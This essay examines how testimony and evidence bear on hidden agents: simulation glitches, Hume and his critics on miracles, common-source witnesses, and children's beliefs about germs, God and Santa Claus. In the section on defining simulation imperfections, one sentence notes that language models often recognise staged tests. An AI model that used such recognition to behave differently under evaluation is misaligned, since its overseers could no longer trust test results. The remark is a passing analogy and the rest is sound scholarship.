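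The physical tests can reveal only an imperfect simulation. If the simulation were perfect, our observations would be equally likely whether or not we were simulated, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, as it is with Descartes' demon. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem because it is meant to raise the probability we should start with, by estimating how many simulated people there are, and doesn't use any observation that favours a simulation.

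*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* describes an objection that the claim to live in a simulation is meaningless, because a perfect simulation would leave no evidence, making the hypothesis unfalsifiable, and an imperfect one wouldn't be a simulation at all. The second part is wrong, since pilots train in imperfect simulators. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) makes a more reasonable complaint, that the hypothesis makes no practical or theoretical difference unless we find a "bug" or something else that could exist only in a simulation. But it might make a practical difference if the simulators were planning to switch the computer off.

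An imperfection in a simulated world can be hard even to define. Language models often recognise staged tests because the situations differ from ordinary ones, but we have no unsimulated universe to compare with ours. If simulators had made a mistake that affected every experiment in the same way, physicists would have taken it for a law of nature. We could recognise it as a mistake only if we had some other reason to expect different laws.

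Simulators could also correct their mistakes after we noticed them. Bostrom suggests that they might monitor what people believe and edit the brains of anyone who had noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation so that the anomaly never happened. Rerunning it would be more thorough, because the anomaly might also have left traces in photographs, instrument readings and other people's memories, and simulators who had to edit these separately might miss one.

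If the simulators repaired its flaws carefully enough, an imperfect simulation would look perfect to the people inside it. The energy limit that Beane and colleagues describe would be harder to repair than a single strange event, because it would affect the same kind of particle everywhere and at all times. But simulators who could edit brains could also change the data whenever someone examined it.

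### What would a glitch show?

If you saw the same stranger in the same red coat on three trains in three cities on one day, it might be an error in the simulation. But you could also have mistaken one person for another or misremembered the coat, or it could be chance. Something with a one-in-a-million chance of happening to a given person on a given day happens to about 8,000 people in the world every day. People tell their friends about such coincidences but rarely mention the days when nothing odd happened.

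Scientific instruments produce false alarms too. In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and some physicists considered whether a grid underlying space could explain the result. The experimenters later traced it to faults in their equipment, including a badly connected cable.

A real discrepancy between measurement and theory can also be hard to explain as the effect of a simulation. When Beane and colleagues wrote their paper, measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, disagreed with theory by more than chance would easily explain. A grid could have caused this disagreement only if its points were nearly 3,000 times farther apart than the cosmic-ray limit allowed. Theorists have since revised their prediction, which removed most of the disagreement.

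The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Aaronson's *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, complains that saying "the programmer did it" explains nothing. This is a fair criticism of explanations invented afterwards. Beane and colleagues mention, for example, that the energy of empty space might be a rounding error, because someone entered zero into the program with too little precision. They admit that nobody can test this at present, and a similar story could explain almost any number. But the hypothesis of a coarse cubic grid predicts the cubic pattern in advance, and failing to find that pattern in a finer search of the right energies would count against the hypothesis.

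A glitch would be good evidence of a simulation only if independent observers could record it and neither faulty instruments nor plausible new physics would be likely to produce it. If the stars briefly formed an error message, for example, many people could photograph it. The message would still tell us little about the simulators, because it might be a real mistake, a joke, or a test of how we would react.

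### Using evidence from inside the simulation

Bostrom's argument seems to undermine itself. It relies on facts about computers and brains that we learned in this world. If we conclude that this world is probably a simulation, we lose our reason to think that those facts also hold outside it. The outer universe might have no computers as powerful as Bostrom expects, or its physics might allow far more powerful ones.

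The usual reply is that it doesn't matter whether the evidence is misleading. If we aren't in a simulation, what we have learned about computers is about the real world, and Bostrom can use it. If we are in one, we may learn nothing about the outer world from the evidence, but we are simulated anyway.

Suppose you find an old leaflet in an archive which says that 999 out of every 1,000 leaflets there are forgeries. If you believe it, you should conclude that this leaflet is probably forged too. But then you no longer have any reason to believe the figure.

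The same is true of the 99.9% in the example at the beginning. The reply makes it hard to accept Bostrom's premises about computing and still be confident that we aren't simulated. It doesn't show that most people like us are simulated, because we could be in the only simulation ever made, in a universe where everyone else is real. We also can't use it to work out how many simulations the outer universe contains.

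In a related objection, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2013 that Bostrom is selectively sceptical, because he assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computers but not about what our own bodies are made of. Someone who trusts her eyes when she reads a physics textbook could equally trust them when she looks at an X-ray of her hand. If the X-ray is good evidence that she is made of flesh and bone, she has the information that Bostrom assumed she lacked, and needn't treat herself as a random member of a mostly simulated population.

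Bostrom's defenders can answer that simulated people would see X-rays exactly like hers, so she can't use the X-ray to tell which kind of person she is. This is a good answer if evidence consists only of how things look to her. An externalist could reply that a real X-ray is better evidence than a simulated one, but as with the demon, this doesn't help her find out which one she is looking at.

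## How do people judge claims about agents they cannot observe?

Most people who believe in a hidden being learned about it from other people, so they have had to judge the witnesses as well as the being. The best-known rule for judging such testimony comes from David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, 1748). Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle itself. If a man said he had seen a dead person come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the man was lying or mistaken, or that the dead person had revived. He thought a lie or mistake was clearly more probable, because lying is common and nobody has ever found a case of a dead person reviving.

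Bayes' rule makes the comparison precise. For a report to make a miracle more probable than not, its likelihood ratio must be greater than the prior odds against the miracle. If those odds are a billion to one, the report must be more than a billion times as likely if the miracle happened as if it didn't.

Earman argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* that Hume's maxim about miracles, on its best reading, is nearly a tautology. It means only that testimony can't make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) thinks Hume meant a more useful rule, to weigh the general reliability of a kind of witness against the improbability of the event. Millican also thinks this method can give the wrong answer.

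The minister and mathematician Richard Price raised the problem soon after Hume wrote. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a newspaper misprints the winning number one time in ten. The paper reports that ticket 79 won. A misprint (10%) is much more likely than a win for ticket 79 (0.1%), so by Hume's method it seems we should not believe the report. But if misprints are random, the report is 90% likely to be right, because a misprint could produce any of 999 wrong numbers and would very rarely produce 79.

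Price went too far in concluding that improbability alone never weakens testimony. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten says that someone drew the white ball. Earman calculates that she has only a 1 in 112 chance of being right. She is as reliable as the newspaper and the event is just as improbable, but every mistake she makes about a black ball leads to the same false report, that the ball was white.

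A motive to lie can make the lottery case like the urn case. If the announcer has bet on 79 and names it every time he lies, the chance that 79 really won also falls to 1 in 112.

Millican therefore revises the maxim to compare the probability of the event with the probability that someone would report that particular event if it hadn't happened. For a resurrection, this means asking how readily people invent or imagine resurrections. Millican thinks Hume's best arguments address this question: people enjoy passing on wonders, believers may lie for a cause they consider holy, and none of the huge number of reported miracles has clearly survived critical scrutiny where that was possible.

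The revised maxim doesn't settle how improbable a miracle is to begin with. A Christian can agree that the dead normally stay dead and still think that God made an exception for Jesus. Millican accepts that counting ordinary deaths doesn't rebut this view. The Christian's estimate of the miracle's probability depends on beliefs about what God would want to do, which sceptical theists say we cannot judge.

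### How many witnesses would be enough?

Suppose the odds against an event are a billion to one, and each witness's report is ten times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. One report brings the odds down to a hundred million to one. Nine independent reports bring them to even, and after twelve, the odds are a thousand to one that the event happened.

Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, used this kind of reasoning against Hume in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. He imagined that a trillion people had died and none had come back to life, so he put the chance of a resurrection at about one in a trillion. If each witness tells ten truths for every falsehood, a resurrection is more likely than not once 13 of them agree that it happened. On a stricter reading of Hume, the chance that the witnesses are wrong must be smaller than the original chance of a resurrection.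 Babbage calculated that 25 witnesses would meet this requirement.

Earman points out that the witnesses don't even have to be reliable. Suppose each of them would report a miracle 80% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. Nobody should trust one such witness, but each report still multiplies the odds that the miracle happened by 4/3, so 73 reports would overcome odds of a billion to one against it.

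Agreement between witnesses about a detail is especially strong evidence. In an example by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which Earman reprints, two witnesses say that someone drew the number 2 from an urn holding the numbers 1 to 100. One tells the truth nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If they are independent, the chance that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080, because two liars choosing separately would seldom pick the same wrong number. If the urn held only 1 and 2, the chance would be 21 in 22. Laplace and Babbage both assume that the witnesses have not colluded.

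### When one source misleads everyone

These calculations need witnesses to be independent, meaning that once you know whether the event happened, one witness's report doesn't help you predict another's. Witnesses can fail this condition without colluding, for example if they read the same book or watched the same conjuror.

Suppose that, if the event didn't happen, there is one chance in a million that a single hidden source would make every witness report it anyway. Suppose also that witnesses always report the event if it happens, and that without the hidden source each has a one in ten chance of reporting it falsely. The odds then change like this:

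| Witnesses who agree | Odds if they are independent | Odds if one source could mislead them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000,000 | About 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 1 to 1,000 | About 1 to 2,000 |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | About 1 to 1,000 |
| 12 | 1,000 to 1 | About 1 to 1,000 |
| 100 | 10⁹¹ to 1 | About 1 to 1,000 |

The first few witnesses are almost as valuable as before, because they make ordinary separate mistakes unlikely. After about nine, further witnesses add almost nothing. If the chance of a common deception is *c*, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, however many people agree. Even a one-in-a-million chance of common deception is a thousand times greater than the chance of the event.

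Earman uses the same objection to explain why he doesn't believe in alien abductions, though many Americans report them. Their drawings of their captors and descriptions of medical examinations are similar, which he attributes to films, news stories and television documentaries. He says hundreds of millions of such witnesses wouldn't convince him, but pieces of a flying saucer might. He thinks researchers could in principle find independent witnesses, although they would have to consider whether human brains are simply prone to such experiences.

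Hume made a similar distinction, though he didn't explain it in these terms. He would have accepted that the whole Earth was dark for eight days in January 1600 if writers in every language and travellers from every country agreed. He would not have believed that Queen Elizabeth died and came back to life a month later, even if her doctors, the court and Parliament all said so, and would have concluded that someone had faked her death. The independence of the witnesses is a good reason to treat the cases differently, because a court could stage a death but couldn't make distant nations remember the same darkness.

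A powerful hidden being would be a common source with far greater reach than a court. If it could make one person see a vision, it could presumably make a thousand people see the same one, so counting the visionaries would not help an observer who took the possibility of such a being seriously. She also couldn't tell from a real miracle which being had performed it.

Testimony also weakens as people pass it on. Suppose each person in a chain repeats a yes-or-no report correctly nine times in ten. The report has a likelihood ratio of 9 when heard from the first person, but only about 1.2 when heard from the tenth. In 1699, John Craig estimated how fast the evidence for Christianity was fading in this way. He assumed Christ would return before the evidence ran out, and used the estimate to work out when. Hume replied that the links in this chain were mostly printers and copyists, who make far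 fewer errors than people retelling a story.

### What children believe about germs and God

Children have to take most evidence about things they cannot observe on trust. Harris and Koenig (2006), in *Trust in Testimony*, note that children learn from other people that the Earth is round and that thinking depends on the brain, and that they learn about God's special powers and the afterlife in the same way.

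People don't treat all such claims alike. *Imagination and Testimony in the Child's Construction of Reality* (Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments in which children were confident that germs, oxygen, and beings such as God and Santa Claus exist, but were more confident about germs and oxygen. The children couldn't see any of them, so the difference probably came from what they had heard about them.

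One possible explanation is the way adults talk. Paul Harris told Live Science (*How Children Learn About God and Science*) that he had no firm explanation, but that people discuss germs in a very matter-of-fact way. A parent who says "wash your hands, they're covered in germs" takes the germs for granted, while one who says "we believe in God" lets the child know that some people don't. Harris also thinks children are good at noticing how much other people agree, according to Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004).

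Comparisons between countries give this idea some support. An interview published by the John Templeton Foundation reports that children in Iran and China, where people speak about religion fairly uniformly, judge the existence of religious and scientific entities in similar ways. In the United States, where beliefs vary more, children's judgements depend on how their parents talk. But *Two Concepts of Belief Strength* cites findings that even in Iran, children and adults are generally less confident about religious entities than scientific ones, so consensus may narrow the gap without closing it. It also warns that people may say they are sure of God partly because religion is central to their identity, in which case the real gap would be larger than it looks.

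Agreement is a reasonable guide if people reached their opinions separately. But a child who only counts believers can't tell whether a thousand adults each checked a claim or all learned it from their parents.

In experiments, children readily go along with adults who make surprising claims. NPR Illinois (2017) describes one in which most children first said the largest of several objects was the heaviest. After an adult said the smallest was the heaviest, only 13% of preschoolers and 8% of elementary school children kept their original answer.

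Children who agree with a claim aloud may not believe it. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found that it was false. Of these, 43% of those who met one experimenter and 29% of those who met another still endorsed the claim, perhaps out of politeness. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* found that most children doubted a surprising claim on most trials, and that older children were more likely to do so.

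Children also use context to judge whether something exists. *When Kids Learn the Truth About Santa, Anything Can Happen*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a study in which researchers told children about invented creatures called surnits, trags and kimps. Children who heard that dragons collected the creatures believed in fewer of them than children who heard that scientists collected them. This is a sensible rule, but a deceiver who knows it can make a false claim more believable by mentioning scientists.

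Repetition can make children lose track of where an idea came from. *From Charitable Inference to Active Credence* (Harris, 2022) describes an experiment in which adults repeatedly asked preschoolers whether they had ever been in a hot-air balloon with their classmates. None of them had, and almost all said no at first, but after several weeks half said yes. Harris suggests that something similar may happen with prayer. A child watches adults speak to someone invisible and makes sense of this by supposing that someone is listening, much as she would accept in a game that an empty teapot holds tea. After enough repetitions, she may forget that she supplied this idea herself. Her own sense that it is true would then seem like additional evidence, although it isn't independent of what the adults say and do.

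### How children find out about Santa Claus

The Santa Claus story is one of the few large deceptions in which the victims are much less capable than the deceivers and nearly always find out. Parents, shops and films all support the story, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command claims to track Santa's sleigh.

*Debunking the Santa myth* (2024) reports two studies of how children stop believing in Santa. In the first, 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 44 of their parents answered questions, and in the second, 383 adults recalled their own childhoods. In both studies, the average age at which children stopped believing was about eight, but it varied a lot. Most participants said that something other people told them had contributed, and some mentioned their own observations or reasoning.

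The McGill Office for Science and Society gives examples from what appears to be the same research. Some cousins spread flour in front of the fireplace to catch Santa's footprints. Their parents avoided the flour, but the children later saw them filling the stockings. Another child signed a letter to Santa with a nickname and got a reply addressed to her full name. A third couldn't understand how Santa would get into a house without a chimney. Children began to doubt at around seven on average, with ages ranging from three and a half to eleven and a half.

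An earlier study found a larger role for children's own efforts. The New Republic's *Surprising Academic Data on What Happens When Kids Learn the Truth* reports that 54% of the children worked out the truth about Santa themselves, 33% learned it from their parents, and 13% did some of each. The two studies' results may be closer than they look, because the earlier categories mention only parents, so a child who worked it out after a classmate's remark might have counted as finding out alone. In the earlier study, 79% of the children had wondered about Santa before they learned the truth.

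Candice Mills, a psychologist who studies the subject, describes how children's own doubts combine with what others tell them in Slashdot's *Psychologists Pinpoint Average Age Children Become Santa Sceptics*, which reposts a Guardian article. Children may already doubt that Santa could travel round the world in one night, but a classmate who says he isn't real "pushes them over the edge".

Children can use reasoning to defend their belief in Santa as well as to question it. Shtulman and Yoo asked 47 children aged three to nine how Santa does what he does. In 40% of the explanations, the children tried to fit his feats into what is physically possible, while in only 14% they appealed to magic, according to WWNO's *Santa Clues* (2014).

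The classmate matters because the parents don't control him. They can disguise their handwriting and step round the flour, but they can't supervise every conversation in the playground. A hundred adults who vouch for Santa are all following the same custom, so the hundredth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. The parents also have little reason to keep up the deception for ever, and many eventually confess.

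A hidden creator that wanted to deceive people might have neither weakness. Nobody would have already discovered the deception, so its victims would have no equivalent of the older children who can tell younger ones about Santa. The Santa studies also rely on memory, and people who feel foolish about having believed for so long may exaggerate how early they had doubts.

### Do people see agents where there are none?

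Some psychologists and anthropologists have proposed that people believe in gods partly because the human mind is too quick to detect agents, beings that act on purpose. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass can assume it is a lion or the wind. If ignoring a lion is a thousand times as harmful as running from the wind, it is better to run whenever the chance of a lion is greater than about one in a thousand. Evolution might therefore have favoured people who often mistook harmless noises for agents, and some of those mistakes might have led to beliefs in spirits and gods.

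This argument explains why someone might run, but not why she would go on believing in the lion. She can think the noise was probably the wind and still run because there is a small chance of a lion. When she looks back and sees only grass, her alarm ends. A belief in an invisible being lasts for years without that alarm, so something else has to maintain it.

Children's explanations also count against a strong version of the hypothesis. Harris reports that when something puzzling happens, children usually offer physical, biological or psychological causes and rarely mention supernatural ones. When researchers ask how someone could have prevented a misfortune, children suggest what a person might have done and hardly ever mention God stepping in. Children with a religious upbringing are more willing to accept stories of divine intervention as true, which suggests that they learned to do so.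 This evidence counts less against a weaker version, in which people are quick to suspect other people and animals, and learn from their culture which invisible agents to suspect.

A related idea is that believing in gods depends on mentalising, the ability to think about other minds. *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* (Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2017) tested this in five studies with more than 67,000 people in total. Questionnaires about empathy and autistic traits did not generally predict belief in supernatural agents in the Netherlands, Switzerland or the United States, though the American data showed a curved relationship. Believers and non-believers did differ in how often, while growing up, they had seen people act on their religion. The studies didn't directly measure how readily people mistake the wind for a lion, so the results count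 more against the mentalising idea than against the false-alarm idea.

### What a sacrifice shows about a speaker

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls actions that back up a person's words "credibility-enhancing displays". Keele University's *Why children really believe in Santa* explains his theory that a learner risks being exploited by people who say things they don't believe, so she should watch what they do and consider how much they would lose by doing it if they were insincere. A man who says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it has given better evidence than one who only says so. Similarly, a believer who fasts, gives away money or accepts prison for a god has shown that he probably means what he says.

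Judging people's sincerity by displays such as prayer is reasonable, especially since people who listen for lies do little better than chance. The results of Maij and colleagues fit the theory but don't prove that the displays caused the belief. Parents who often pray in front of their children probably also talk more about God, and believers may remember more of their parents' praying.

Parents can also use displays to deceive. They help write letters to Santa, put out biscuits and get up at night to fill stockings. A child may reasonably think that her parents wouldn't go to this trouble unless they believed in Santa, when in fact they enjoy it. *The child's pantheon* notes that Santa, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy are unusual in requiring believers to perform actions, so the child joins in the display too.

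A sincere speaker can still be wrong. Suppose a man says that the creator has spoken to him. If this happened, he would certainly say so. If it didn't, there is one chance in 1,000 that he would say it sincerely, perhaps because of a vivid dream, and one in 1,000 that he would make it up. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.002, or 500. He then gives away everything he owns, which convinces you that he isn't lying. This rules out one of the two ways his claim could be false and raises the ratio to 1,000. Further sacrifices couldn't raise it higher, because they would only confirm that he is sincere.

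People have died for religions that contradict one another, so at least some of them were sincerely mistaken. A hidden deceiver would also benefit from choosing honest messengers, because a prophet who believed his message would pass any test of sincerity, and the people testing him might never think to ask whether he had been deceived.

### Why germs are easier to check than gods

Most adults have never identified a bacterium themselves. They know about germs in much the same way as they know about God, from what parents, teachers and books have told them. *Social learning of scientific and religious views* (2026) makes this point about adults as well as children. Any good reason to be more confident about germs has to come from what the original sources of the claims were able to do.

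Harris says that people treat germs and electricity as ordinary parts of the world, whose presence or absence makes a regular, measurable difference. Scientists can use that difference to check one another's claims. They can use instruments that work on different principles. A flaw in a glass lens might create a false speck, but an electron microscope, which has no glass lens, would be unlikely to show the same one. They can also intervene, for example by killing the bacteria in one of two flasks of broth and seeing whether only the other spoils.

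Rival teams also have a motive to find each other's mistakes. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, and other scientists in France soon reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory the next year and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. The observers kept reporting the same results. Many sincere witnesses had agreed, but they shared an expectation about what they would see, so this one test by an outsider was better evidence than a hundred more such witnesses would have been.

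In the example with the hidden source, a thirteenth witness added almost no evidence because whatever misled the first twelve would have misled him too. A different instrument or a hostile visitor can add much more, because either is less likely to be affected by the same mistake. Scientists sometimes share an error for years through a common theory or supplier, but they can look for the shared cause and try to work without it.

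These methods are hard to apply to a hidden creator. No one can run a controlled experiment that excludes the creator, or compare our world with one that has no creator. Believers and sceptics are rivals, and different religions have good reason to expose one another's false miracles, but they have no agreed experiment to repeat.

Unlike a germ, the creator would also be an agent, so it could know that it was being studied and decide to behave differently. Researchers could compare patients who are prayed for with patients who aren't, but a god that preferred to stay hidden could treat both groups alike, and a deceiver could win the researchers' trust by helping the first group. Researchers could learn something about a being from the result only if they already had some idea of how it would respond to the test.

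Even for germs, these checks protect only against ordinary mistakes and human frauds, which can't reach every laboratory at once as Descartes' demon could.
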